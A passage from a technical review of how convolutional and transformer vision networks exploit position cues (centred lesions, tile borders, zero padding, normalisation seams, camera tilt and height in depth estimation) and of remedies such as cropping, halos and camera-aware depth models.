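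So the reviewer may have been right about machine learning in general, but not about this field. One explanation is the way models are scored. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers avoid random cropping because it can remove the lesion, which makes it less attractive when lesions are centred in the validation images too. A developer who adds it may see the benchmark score fall slightly while the model gets better at handling off-centre lesions, which the benchmark hardly tests. The two-point drop on MS-COCO is consistent with this explanation.

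The table lists CA-Net as trained with cropping, which complicates another part of their reply. To show that the failure was not artificial, they pointed to figures in two published papers where models such as U-Net and CA-Net miss lesions near the border. Those failures might have occurred because CA-Net was retrained differently for a comparison, or because the crops seldom put a lesion at the edge. They might also be unrelated to the centring of the training images.

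The survey ends in 2022, and practice since then is harder to judge. *MedLiteNet* (2025), which presents a small segmentation network, reports using both random crops and translation on ISIC 2018, a later collection of the same kind, but one paper can't show a trend.

Another reviewer asked when off-centre lesions would occur in practice, since a dermatoscope centres the lesion. Lin and colleagues pointed to phone apps for remote diagnosis, where people take their own photographs less carefully, and to some dermatology collections in which lesions are not centred. The bias may do little harm in a clinic that always uses a dermatoscope in the standard way.

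### Centred targets in other benchmarks

Lin and colleagues also plotted the positions of mask centres in ISIC 2017 and three other medical collections: LIDC-IDRI (lung nodules in CT scans), BraTS (brain tumours in MRI) and a set of prostate MRI scans. They describe all four as centre-cropped. In their reply to the reviewers, they named five public competitions with the same bias, including SegRap and BONBID-HIE. They think shortcuts probably affect the scores in such competitions.

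That is plausible, but the plots show only that a model could learn this cue, not that any model does. The centre of a mask doesn't show how far the mask extends, and a large organ can be centred and still touch the border. The reason for the centring also differs between collections. Nodules can occur in many parts of the lungs, so a nodule appears in the middle of the picture because someone cropped the scan around it. The rim of a brain scan usually lies outside the head, where there is no tumour, so it is reasonable for a model to expect background there.

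The same worry applies to MRI scans of the spinal cord. *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) describes scans in which the cord is always in the middle, so a network could learn that the centre usually contains grey matter without learning its shape. The study used strong geometric changes to the training images to break this link between position and tissue.

The clearest recent measurement on patients comes from CT. In *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations*, Rocholl, Smit and colleagues (2025) tested ULS23, a model that outlines many kinds of lesion. Its input is a block of 256×256×128 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), with one target lesion expected at the centre. They took the 30 lesions that the model had outlined best in scans of people with metastatic melanoma, and moved the block away from each lesion in steps of 5 mm, up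 to 50 mm. The lesions stayed whole and kept their size, and the researchers chose directions that kept the block from extending past the scan into blank space.

The Dice score stayed high for lesions up to about 20 mm from the centre and then dropped almost to zero. At typical CT resolutions, a lesion 20 mm from the centre is still far from the edge of such a block, so the model had learned to ignore off-centre lesions, not just those near the border. Rocholl and colleagues changed the position but not the padding, so their result doesn't show how the model locates the centre.

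The ULS23 model's bias towards the centre was partly deliberate, unlike the bias in skin images. Users indicate which lesion to outline by centring the input on it. The model was therefore trained on blocks centred on the target lesion, with the usual division into patches switched off to preserve information about position. Many of the training scans also contained other lesions that nobody had outlined, which taught the model to treat lesions away from the centre as background.

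This works as long as the user can supply an accurate centre. In follow-up scans, software estimates each lesion's position by aligning the new scan with the old one, and Rocholl and colleagues found that a notable number of these estimates were off by more than 10 mm. Dice scores were significantly lower at follow-up than at baseline, and the share of lesions the system missed or confused with something else rose from 26.3% to 31.8%. Treatment also changes lesions' appearance, so misalignment may not explain the whole decline. Training with more varied positions should make the model tolerate larger errors, but if a block contained several lesions, the model would then need another way to identify the one the user meant.

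## Tile borders in satellite and microscope images

Satellite and microscope images are often too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts them into tiles, which creates extra borders. It segments each tile separately and stitches the masks together. The aerial photographs of buildings in *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* are 5,000×5,000 pixels each, and a slide scanner can produce an image of more than 10 billion pixels. A network's feature maps take up several times as much memory as the image, and they have to fit on a graphics processor (GPU). Tiling is still normal practice. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (2026), for example, hardware limits determined the tile size.

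When a tile border splits a roof, the network may recognise the roof in only one of the two tiles. Where tiles overlap, the network processes the same pixels twice with different surroundings and can give them two different labels. *Segmenting Low-Contrast XCTs of Concrete* (2026) reports such mismatches along the seams between 256×256 tiles cut from X-ray scans. In microscopy, a biologist could mistake a seam for a cell boundary.

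### More errors near the edge

*Tiling and Stitching* measured how a U-Net's error rate changes across a tile. The original U-Net has no zero padding, so its convolutions trim 92 pixels from each side, and a tile 572 pixels wide produces a mask 388 pixels wide. Every label in that mask depends only on real pixels. Adding zero padding raised the error rate by up to 35% at the edges. The wording suggests that this is a relative increase, which would turn an error rate of 4% into 5.4%. Without padding, the error rate was roughly the same across the mask.

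At least three things could cause the extra errors:

- **Zeros in the computation.** Filters near the border process zeros in place of real features.
- **Missing context.** A grey strip at the edge of a tile could be a roof or a road, and the pixels that would settle the question are in the next tile.
- **A learned association.** The network may have learned that pixels near a border usually have a certain label, as with centred skin lesions.

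The experiment can't separate the effect of the zeros from that of the missing context. Removing the padding gets rid of the zeros, but it also restricts the mask to pixels whose full surroundings are in the tile. The study treats the two causes as equivalent.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the network learned to associate borders with a label, though this is less likely here than in skin images. Tile borders cut through a city regardless of where the buildings are, so closeness to a border is a poor predictor of the label. However, a network that lacks context may predict the most common label, which in most aerial scenes is "background". It would then miss buildings near the border, much like a U-Net trained on centred lesions. The study counted missed and falsely marked pixels together, so its error rates don't show whether this happened.

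Tile borders can also mislead a network during training. *Improving deep learning-based segmentation of diatoms in gigapixel-sized virtual slides* studies the segmentation of diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells. Diatoms cut by a tile border looked like broken fragments, which the network was supposed to ignore. Positioning the tiles around whole diatoms and deleting the cut ones from the training masks made the network's detections substantially more precise, although part of the gain may have come from using about three times as many training tiles. If the deleted diatoms counted as background, this change would teach a padded network to associate the border with background, but the share of diatoms the network found hardly changed.

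### Disagreement without padding

In *Systematic Evaluation of Image Tiling Adverse Effects on Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Reina, Panchumarthy and colleagues (2020) trained a U-Net without padding to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. Shifting the input by one pixel still changed some labels along the tumour's edge. Labels also changed in a padded U-Net after shifts of two pixels. Strides can explain these changes, because with four pooling layers only shifts by multiples of 16 should leave the output unchanged, but the paper concluded that strides could not fully explain the problem.

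Their satellite results suggest that padding isn't the main reason small tiles do worse. As the tiles grew from 128 to 496 pixels wide, the Dice score for buildings rose from 0.873 to 0.918 with zero padding and from 0.865 to 0.918 without it. They trained a separate network for each size, so the small-tile networks had less context to learn from. In one example, a network trained on small tiles merged the six or so houses around a cul-de-sac into one mass.

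### How normalisation makes tiles disagree

Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, found another source of disagreement, which affects even pixels that padding can't reach. Most segmentation networks normalise their features between layers to keep training stable. They subtract a mean μ from each value *x* and divide by a standard deviation σ:

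y = (x − μ) / σ

Instance normalisation, a common method, subtracts a feature's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, both computed from the tile that the network is processing. Suppose a feature has the value 6 at some pixel in a cell nucleus. In a tile with few nuclei, where the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the normalised value is (6 − 2)/2 = 2, ignoring the tiny constant that the full formula adds to avoid division by zero. In an overlapping tile crowded with nuclei, where the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, the normalised value is 0.5. The next layer therefore receives different values for the same pixel. Every pixel in the tile affects the mean, so the receptive field is effectively the whole tile, and no amount of overlap can remove the seams.

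Buglakova and colleagues tested this on 3D microscope images of lab-grown tumour tissue (organoids), plant ovules and mouse embryos. They ran a 3D U-Net on pairs of overlapping tiles and compared the predictions only at pixels whose surroundings lay fully inside both tiles. They measured tile mismatch, which is 1 minus the Dice score between the two predictions, so 0 means perfect agreement. The table shows the median mismatch for object boundaries, followed by the Dice score against the true boundaries.

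| Normalisation | Mismatch: organoids | Plants | Embryos | Dice: organoids | Plants | Embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Batch renormalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Batch normalisation uses the current tiles' statistics during training and saved averages afterwards. Every tile then gets the same μ and σ, which removes the mismatch, but the network has to work with statistics it didn't train on. Large 3D tiles fill the GPU's memory, so the team trained on one tile at a time, and the saved averages represented individual tiles poorly. When they switched the trained network back to each tile's own statistics, its Dice score for organoid boundaries recovered from 0.49 to 0.75, but the seams returned.

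Batch renormalisation starts training with the current tile's statistics and gradually moves to the saved averages before training ends. It removed the mismatch and lowered boundary Dice by at most 0.02 compared with instance normalisation. For the material between cells in the organoids, it raised the score from 0.61 to 0.85. That material can fill a whole tile, and instance normalisation magnifies the noise in a nearly uniform tile because σ is small. This may also explain the false structures the team saw in dim background areas. Batch renormalisation adds settings to tune, and the team found it very important to let training converge before the switch.

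The mismatch can occur without the network learning any link between a tile's statistics and a label, so it isn't a shortcut. It is small when every tile looks much like the whole image, and it grew when the team used networks on unfamiliar images. With instance normalisation, a network trained on embryos had a mismatch of 0.10 on plants, twice that of a network trained on plants.

### Overlapping tiles and cropping

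A simple remedy for missing context is to give the network a wider tile than it needs and discard the outer part of the mask. The discarded frame is called a halo. *Exact Tile-Based Segmentation Inference for Images Larger than GPU Memory* (2021) gives a formula for the halo that a U-Net needs:

halo = Σ 2^l × ⌊k/2⌋

The sum runs over the convolutions on the longest path through the network. For each, *k* is the kernel's width, ⌊k/2⌋ is half that width rounded down, and *l* is the number of times the network has halved the feature map at that point. A 3×3 kernel contributes 1 pixel at full size and 16 at the bottom of a standard U-Net. The contracting path and bottom layers contribute 62 pixels and the expanding path contributes 30, for a total of 92. The study rounds this up to 96, the next multiple of 16, because the tiles have to stay aligned with the pooling layers.

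The study compared tiled and untiled masks of stem cell images, using tiles 512 pixels wide.

| Halo in pixels | Pixels with a changed label | Run time relative to no tiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061% | 1.08 |
| 48 | 0.009% | 1.61 |
| 96 | 0 | 2.58 |

With the full halo, tiling changed no labels. The run time rose because only the central 320×320 pixels of each tile, 39% of its area, went into the final mask. Without a halo, tiling changed very few labels, but these would tend to be near the seams, where changes are most visible.

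Exact cropping gets harder as networks get deeper. FC-DenseNet-103, a network with about 100 layers, needs a halo of 1,120 pixels, so a tile would have to be more than 2,240 pixels wide to produce any usable output. In practice, a smaller halo may be enough. A smaller network of the same type needs 384 pixels in theory, but halos wider than 192 pixels brought no benefit in the study. The method also requires fixed normalisation statistics, so it can't remove the mismatch that instance normalisation causes.

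*Tiling and Stitching* recommends using much larger tiles after training than during it, and cropping 20 to 40 pixels from each side if accuracy matters most. In a tile 500 pixels wide, 29% of the pixels lie within 40 pixels of an edge, compared with 6% in a tile 2,500 pixels wide. Larger tiles also ran faster because there were fewer to process. However, larger tiles don't suit every network. The concrete study got its best results with tiles of the same size as in training, and Buglakova and colleagues found that predictions depended strongly on tile size in networks with instance normalisation.

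### Averaging overlapping tiles

A program can average the outer predictions with those from neighbouring tiles instead of discarding them. nnU-Net, a widely used package that automatically configures a segmentation network for each dataset, weights each prediction by its position, from 1 at the centre of the tile to 0 at the border. When tiles overlap by half, as in *Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* (2026), the network processes most pixels of a 2D image four times. In a 3D scan with the same overlap in every direction, it would process most of them eight times.

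*Beyond Isotropic Assumptions* (2026), a paper on segmenting a thin membrane in kidney tissue, reports that weighted averaging reduced artefacts at tile edges but does not say by how much. Buglakova and colleagues point out that averaging smooths the seams without removing their cause, so the predictions for two tiles can still conflict over an object even when the stitched mask looks continuous.

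In *Tiling and Stitching*, plain averaging of predictions over 15 shifted copies of each image took 15 times as much processing, but it hardly improved the unpadded U-Net and only modestly improved DeepLabV2, a zero-padded network. How predictions are averaged can matter more than the averaging itself. Reina and colleagues combined five overlapping tiles per brain slice and got a Dice score of 0.860 when they averaged the network's probabilities before rounding them to 0 or 1, but 0.900 when they rounded first. In their 3D network, the order made almost no difference.

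Measuring seams used to require either the separate tiles or a correct answer to compare against. Carrara, Kukde and colleagues (2026), in *SWITi*, introduced a test that needs only the stitched image. It compares the changes in brightness across a seam with those just beside it, and flags a tile if the difference is larger than chance would explain. The test would flag about 5% of tiles even in a perfectly seamless image.

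Carrara and colleagues used the test on networks that separate overlapping structures in fluorescence microscope images. With central cropping alone, it flagged between 57% and 99% of tiles, depending on the images and the structure. Averaging the central parts of shifted tiles reduced this to between 27% and 77%, so many seams remained detectable. The averaging added almost no computation, because these networks produce a different random sample on every run and users already average many samples. An ordinary segmentation network gives the same output every time, so it would need extra runs to average shifted tiles. The test can also miss seams in blurred images, so they recommend reporting its results with a measure of image quality.

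### Replacing the zeros

Other remedies keep the tile as it is and fill the padding with something more plausible than zeros. The simplest is reflection padding.

*Partial Convolution based Padding* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2018) keeps the zero padding but scales up the convolution's result to compensate. At a straight edge, a 3×3 kernel covers six real pixels and three zeros, so the method multiplies the result by 9/6. At a corner, the kernel covers only four real pixels, so the factor is 9/4. On a uniform image, an averaging filter then gives the same value at the border as in the middle.

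In *Context-aware Padding for Semantic Segmentation*, Huang, Proesmans and Van Gool (2021) train four small networks, one for each side of the image, to predict the pixels just outside it from a strip just inside. They pad only the first layer with these predictions, and the deeper layers still use zeros. In *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding*, Mukai and Yamanaka (2023) also calculate the padding from nearby values, but they train this step together with the segmentation network. Their method, PP-Pad, is therefore trained to produce whatever padding gives the best masks, even if it doesn't look like a continuation of the image.

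Niemitalo, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, extend each feature map outwards without training a padding network. For each map, they calculate the weights that best predict a pixel as a weighted sum of its neighbours, then apply those weights repeatedly to fill in the padding. They tested the method on sharpening coarse satellite images (super-resolution), not on segmentation.

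The table compares each method with zero padding. The results from 2018 to 2023 come from an older generation of networks, so the gains may not carry over to current ones.

| Padding | Test | Result compared with zeros | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (Mukai and Yamanaka, 2023) | Everyday photographs | mIoU fell from 33.2% to 30.4% | Not reported |
| Partial convolution (2018) | Street scenes | mIoU rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points on whole images and about 0.4 on tiles | 3–4% more running time |
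| Context-aware (2021) | Street scenes | mIoU rose from 76.4% to 77.3% | About 4% more training time, plus training the padding networks |
| Context-aware (2021) | Satellite land cover | mIoU rose from 45.2% to 47.8% | Not reported separately |
| PP-Pad (2023) | Everyday photographs | mIoU rose from 33.2% to 34.9% | Three times the training time, 32% more running time |
| Linear prediction (2025) | Satellite super-resolution | Squared error fell by 0.5–0.7% | 25–72% fewer pixels processed per second |

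The gains were larger near the border, as expected. Partial convolution added 1.2 points when Liu and colleagues scored only the border of each image, and linear prediction reduced the error in the outermost strip by 1.3–1.9%. The whole-image gains from partial convolution are less certain because repeated training runs of the same network sometimes differed by as much as the gain.

Replacing zero padding with PP-Pad only slightly reduced the disagreement between overlapping tiles. Mukai and Yamanaka cut many overlapping crops from each photograph and counted the pixels that got different labels in different crops. The share was 65% with zero padding and 61% with the version of PP-Pad that did best on this measure. In one example, a crop showed only part of a dog, and the zero-padded network labelled some of it "bird". The network with PP-Pad labelled that crop correctly, but overall disagreement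 stayed high, which suggests that zero padding caused only a small part of it.

Niemitalo and colleagues' results help to separate the effect of zero padding from that of missing context. Replacing the zeros with the best linear prediction reduced the error by 0.7%. Keeping the zeros but leaving the outermost four pixels out of both training and scoring reduced it by 2.4%. In a tiled image, an overlapping tile would give those pixels more of their real surroundings. Missing context therefore seems to have caused more error than the zeros in this task. When the team cropped 20 pixels from each side, the choice of padding no longer made a measurable difference, and they could no longer see the seams.

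The ranking was different for street scenes. For one pair of networks, Liu and colleagues found that partial convolution raised the mIoU on separate tiles from 79.5% to 79.9%, while overlapping the tiles by a third raised it to 79.7%. Doing both raised it to 80.1%. Partial convolution was part of training, so it may have improved the network's features everywhere, while the overlap could help only near the seams.

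Developers can't safely change the padding of a trained network without retraining it. When Liu and colleagues took an image classifier trained with zeros and switched it to partial convolution, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 59.8%. Switching a classifier from partial convolution to zeros lowered accuracy by less than one point. The classifier trained with zeros had clearly adapted to them, but this doesn't show that it associated them with any particular label. Cropping needs no retraining, and it gives the network real pixels wherever a neighbouring tile exists. A network that labels every pixel still needs padding at the outer edge of the satellite image or slide, where there is no neighbouring tile.

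## Crop height and camera position in depth estimation

Many networks that estimate depth change their estimates when a photograph is cropped at a different height, even though the crop does not change any object's distance from the camera. They do so because they rely on how low in the frame an object appears. Unlike a caliper mark or a tile border, this cue has a basis in geometry, and it works well as long as the camera position matches the one used in training.

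### Two cues to distance

One photograph doesn't determine distance, because a small object nearby can look exactly like a large one far away. A network has to fill the gap with regularities learned in training, and street scenes offer two good ones. One is known size. If an object is *H* metres high and takes up *h* pixels in the image, its distance is

Z = fH/h

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 720, a car 1.5 m high that appears 54 pixels tall is 20 m away.

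The other cue is height in the frame. Suppose a level camera is *Y* metres above flat ground, and an object touches the ground *y* pixels below the centre of the image. Then

Z = fY/y

This follows from similar triangles. The line of sight to the contact point drops *Y* metres over *Z* metres, which is the same ratio as *y* pixels to *f* pixels inside the camera. The formula doesn't include the object's size, so it also works for kinds of object that weren't in the training images.

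The formula holds only for flat ground and a known camera position. If the road climbs, a car ahead appears higher in the frame and the formula puts it too far away. If someone mounts the camera higher without updating *Y*, every contact point appears lower and every estimate is too short. Tilting the camera moves the whole scene up or down, so *y* has to be measured from the horizon instead of the image centre. With *f* = 720, one degree of tilt moves the horizon by about 13 pixels.

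In most driving datasets, the camera never changes. *GenDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2023) points out that training on such images does not reward a network for estimating the camera's height or tilt. The network can instead learn a fixed rule that converts image rows into distances.

### Cars pasted into street scenes

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested MonoDepth to find out which cue networks use to estimate depth. MonoDepth is a convolutional network trained on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes from a camera fixed to a car. They cut cars out of KITTI images, pasted them into free spaces in others, and simulated moving each car up to three times as far away. In one set of images they changed both the car's size and its position, as real movement would. In another they changed only its size, and in a third only its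 position.

| What changed with distance | MonoDepth's estimate |
|---|---|
| Size and position | Close to correct |
| Position only | Slightly too far, and more variable |
| Size only | No change |

When a car was shrunk to a third of its size with its wheels on the same image row, the network's distance estimate stayed the same. The first set shows that pasting alone didn't disrupt the network's estimates. Three other networks, trained in different ways, also did not respond to size alone.

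The network still has to find where an object meets the road. MonoDepth missed a fridge and a dog pasted onto the street, but detected them once van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow underneath. Nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow. Relying on the shadow is more like an ordinary shortcut than relying on position, because an object can block the road without casting a dark shadow.

### Cropping to imitate a tilted camera

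A network could use position safely if it also located the horizon in each image. Van Dijk and de Croon first tested whether MonoDepth does this on unmodified KITTI images, in which the car's movements and slopes in the road shift the horizon by up to about 10 pixels. They got the true horizon from laser measurements, and MonoDepth's horizon by fitting a line to its estimates for the road surface and extending that line to infinite distance.

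The regression coefficient was 0.60, so a 10-pixel shift in the true horizon corresponded to an average shift of 6 pixels in the depth map. The coefficient would be 1 for a network that fully tracked the horizon and 0 for one that treated the camera as fixed. Errors in the laser-based estimate of the true horizon could also have lowered the coefficient.

Van Dijk and de Croon's second test avoids that problem by cutting seven crops from each image, at heights up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, so the shift is known exactly. This imitates tilting the camera by 2 to 3 degrees. In a preprint on MonoDepth alone, they report a coefficient of 0.71, which means the network missed 29% of the shift. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and all four underestimated sideways tilt (roll) in a similar test.

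The uncorrected part of the shift can change the estimated distance considerably. For a camera with *f* = 720 pixels at a height of 1.65 m, an object that touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 m away. If a crop moves the whole picture by 30 pixels and the network corrects for 71% of that, 8.7 pixels remain. The network then treats the object as if it were 68.7 or 51.3 pixels below the horizon, depending on the direction of the shift, which gives a distance of 17.3 or 23.2 m.

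| Share of the shift corrected | Picture moves down | Picture moves up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.8 m | 19.8 m |
| 71% | 17.3 m | 23.2 m |
| 0% | 13.2 m | 39.6 m |

The error grows quickly with distance. For an object 59.4 m away, only 20 pixels below the horizon, the same 8.7 pixels change the estimate to 41 or 105 m, depending on the direction. These figures assume that the network estimates distance to obstacles the same way as distance to the road surface. Van Dijk and de Croon also measured the networks' distance estimates for obstacles directly and found that they changed with the crop. They concluded that the networks use an object's position in the frame more than its distance from the horizon, which cropping doesn't change. They didn't test how the networks determine position, though zero padding could provide it.

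### A sound cue outside its conditions

Vertical position meets all three conditions for a shortcut once the camera changes. But as with lungs in chest X-rays, there is a reason it correlates with the right answer. Koledić and colleagues argue in *GenDepth* that ignoring the cue is "both impossible and undesirable", because a network that relies on size will do badly wherever it finds no familiar objects. In their view, the problem is that the network isn't given the camera's position.

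Their own simulator test is consistent with this explanation. They trained a network with one fixed camera and then changed one setting at a time. Changing the tilt, camera height, vertical focal length or vertical image centre made the depth estimates worse, even though the network still outlined objects correctly. Changing the horizontal focal length did not.

*GVDepth*, the follow-up by Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), is a stronger test because it keeps the position cue and supplies the actual camera's height, tilt and focal length. For every pixel, the network predicts the row where that point would meet the ground if it dropped straight down. The ground formula then uses the camera's values to convert that row into metres. The table gives the average relative error, in percent, of networks trained only on KITTI and tested on five driving collections.

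| Method | KITTI | DrivingStereo | Waymo | Argoverse | DDAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth predicted directly | 6.0 | 25.6 | 31.6 | 46.3 | 16.1 |
| Size cue, corrected for focal length | 5.8 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Position cue, corrected for camera | 5.7 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Both cues | 5.7 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 11.8 |

The four methods perform almost equally on KITTI, so a standard test would have missed the problem. All four were tested on the same new streets in the other collections, so the differences between them come from how they handle the camera. The corrected position cue cut the error by more than half compared with direct prediction on three of the four new collections. On DDAD it was only slightly better by this measure, and worse by two others. The large gains on the other three support treating position as a sound cue that fails when its conditions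 are not met, and they suggest that the better remedy is to supply those conditions.

That remedy needs accurate camera measurements, and the team had to calibrate camera heights and tilts itself because the published values were sometimes missing or wrong. Position also wasn't always a better cue than size. For a network trained on DDAD and tested on KITTI, the error was 22.2% with position and 12.5% with size.

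### Crop, tilt and height in current models

Newer models train on more varied images and depend less on position alone. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated the pasted-car and crop tests with DPT, a transformer. DPT still used the contact point but also benefited from the car's size, and it followed crop shifts better than MonoDepth. It had trained on images from many cameras before training on KITTI, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the architecture.

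Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, tested a different crop, the digital zoom on a phone. They cropped the centre of each of 800 photographs and enlarged it to full size. Estimated depth should stay the same, because zooming by a factor *s* changes only the focal length. They describe each model by an exponent α, where estimated depth is proportional to s^(−α). A correct model has α = 0, while α = 1 means the model responds as if the camera had moved closer.

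| Model | Source of the camera's focal length | α |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small version | None | 0.95 |
| Depth Pro, MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 | Estimated from the image | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Depth Pro | True value after the crop | −0.03 |
| Metric3D v2 | True value after the crop | −0.07 |
| Metric3D v2 | Old value from before the crop | 0.93 |

In one street scene, a threefold zoom changed Depth Anything V2's depth estimate for the same points from 28.5 m to 7.8 m. Depth Pro's error nearly disappeared when it was given the true focal length, so the error came mainly from its own estimate of the focal length.

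Noor and Arifin conclude that Depth Anything V2 judges distance mainly from apparent size, but their test can't fully separate size from position. A twofold zoom on a level street scene doubles both a car's height in pixels and its distance below the horizon, so estimating distance from either cue gives half the original value. Pasting in cars and varying their size and position separately would distinguish the two cues. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) did something similar with vision-language models, which answer questions about images instead of producing depth maps. Many of them did worse when either vertical position or size conflicted with the true depth order of two objects.

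In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine depth models on 38 synthetic scenes, changing one thing at a time. Their instability score, which measures how much a model's error varies, averaged 0.18 for changes of lighting, 0.35 for turning or tilting the camera, 0.42 for roll, and 0.55 for changing the focal length while moving the camera to keep the object the same size. Tilt looks less serious in this benchmark, but the scores mostly show how far the object's shape gets distorted. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled each prediction to fit the object's true depth, which removes any error in its overall distance, the main error that a misplaced horizon would cause.

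People also tend to hold cameras level. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) rotated the images in five collections by random angles and measured the average relative error, again after rescaling.

| Model | Level | Up to 15° | Up to 45° | Up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 13.0% | 14.6% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 9.6% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 12.7% |
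| Tang and colleagues' baseline | 10.0% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Baseline plus rotated training images | 10.4% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Rotated images, extra tasks and levelling | 9.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The extra tasks had answers that don't depend on rotation, such as whether one object partly hides another. For levelling, a second network estimated each test image's roll, and the team rotated the image back by that angle before estimating depth. Without levelling, rotated images and extra tasks together gave an error of 11.4% for rotations up to 90°. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, so Tang and colleagues randomly cropped the rotated training images to keep the network from learning to use the padded borders as a cue.

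Camera height matters when a company moves a model from cars to trucks. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that draw 3D boxes around vehicles. When they raised the simulated camera by 0.76 m, one detector's average precision fell from 54% to 7%. Supplying the true depths brought it back to 39%, far more than correcting either of the other two coordinates did. The average depth error was only 0.63 m, but under the strict overlap test an error that small could make a detection count as a miss. If the camera had started at 1.65 m, a network using only a fixed row-to-distance rule would have underestimated every distance by about 32%, so this detector must have used other cues too.

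### Training changes that reduce the dependence

Several groups have tried to weaken the link between image rows and depth by rearranging the training images. *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) joins parts of two scenes. *URCDC-Depth* (2023) cuts half of its training images at a random height and swaps the upper and lower parts. *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) uses vertical and tiled crops, so that the lower part of an image isn't always close to the camera, and reports better depth estimates on walls. These methods discourage the position cue even where it would be correct, and Koledić and colleagues object to this.

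Ordinary random cropping, the remedy for centred skin lesions, is harder to use here. The direct-prediction networks in *GVDepth* still transferred badly after training with random cropping and resizing. In *Camera Pose Matters*, Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020) explain that a crop acts like a photograph from a camera whose optical centre is off to one side. Crops that keep the original depth values can confuse the network if the developer doesn't also give it the shifted centre. They found that only large crops helped.

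Developers disagree on the correct depth for an enlarged crop. *PlaneDepth* (2022) divides the depth by the enlargement factor, so that closer objects still look larger, while Noor and Arifin's zoom test requires the depth to stay the same. Both approaches are consistent, but *PlaneDepth* treats the camera as unchanged and the scene as closer, so a model that learned its rule perfectly would fail the zoom test.

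Zhao and colleagues simulate turning the camera and recalculate every depth value for the new view. They also give the network an extra input channel that shows, for each pixel, how far away the floor or ceiling of an empty room would be, given the camera's height, tilt and roll. Each method improved results on unusual camera positions, and using both worked best. Repeating images from the rare camera positions in training made results worse.

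When no sensor supplies the camera's position, a network can try to estimate it. In *DAPM*, Ling, Diao and colleagues (2026) do this for drones, whose height and tilt change constantly. Their network estimates the height, tilt, roll and field of view, calculates the depth that flat ground would have, and uses the result to refine its depth map. They trained and tested it on simulated images that cover these settings evenly. Noor and Arifin's results show the weakness of this approach, since the focal lengths that models estimated grew only 1.6 to 2.1 times at threefold zoom.

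Kumar and colleagues average two depth estimates, one learned directly and one calculated from the ground formula using the new camera height. In their tests the two erred in opposite directions, and averaging them improved performance at new heights by more than 45%. Their proof that the ground formula overestimates distance from a higher camera is doubtful, because it drops a term that would cancel the error. The formula is exact on flat ground when the height and contact point are correct. The overestimates they measured may come from misplaced contact points.

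Noor and Arifin fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to give the same depths before and after a zoom, without using any true depths. Enlarged crops are blurry, so the network at first learned a new shortcut, using blur to detect the zoom. After they added a penalty for responding to blur, α fell to 0.05 on KITTI and 0.07 on a collection of indoor scenes. But agreement between zooms doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the street scene above, the fine-tuned model estimated 34.7, 35.5 and 34.8 m at the three zoom levels, while the laser measurement was 21.3 m.

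## Position, padding and camera traces in vision transformers

Convolutional networks pick up position as a side effect of zero padding, whereas the designers of vision transformers, such as the depth model DPT, supply it as an input. Lin and colleagues ran their skin experiment only on a convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether a transformer would also miss lesions near the border or, if it did, whether changing the padding would help. Work from 2026 shows that several widely used transformers carry a strong position signal, which can degrade their masks.

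### Why a transformer needs a position code

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A 224×224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens. To get the weights, the layer scores how well each pair of tokens matches, and a function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

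Nothing in the calculation depends on where the patches came from. If someone shuffled them, the same features would come out in shuffled order. Designers therefore add a position code. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, compare several kinds, including these:

- A learned code adds a vector to each token before the first layer, with a different vector for each place in the image.
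- A rotary code (RoPE) works inside every layer. It rotates the vectors used for scoring by an angle that depends on the patch's position, so the score reflects how far apart two patches are.
- ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers each score by an amount that grows with the distance between the two patches.

Non-overlapping patches can cover an image without zero padding, so there may be no padding to replace. Even if there is, replacing it would leave the position encoding in place. Many segmentation transformers also have a convolutional decoder, which can add padding as a second source of position information. Random cropping should still help, because it weakens the link between position and label regardless of how the network gets position information.

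### Patches that match by coordinate

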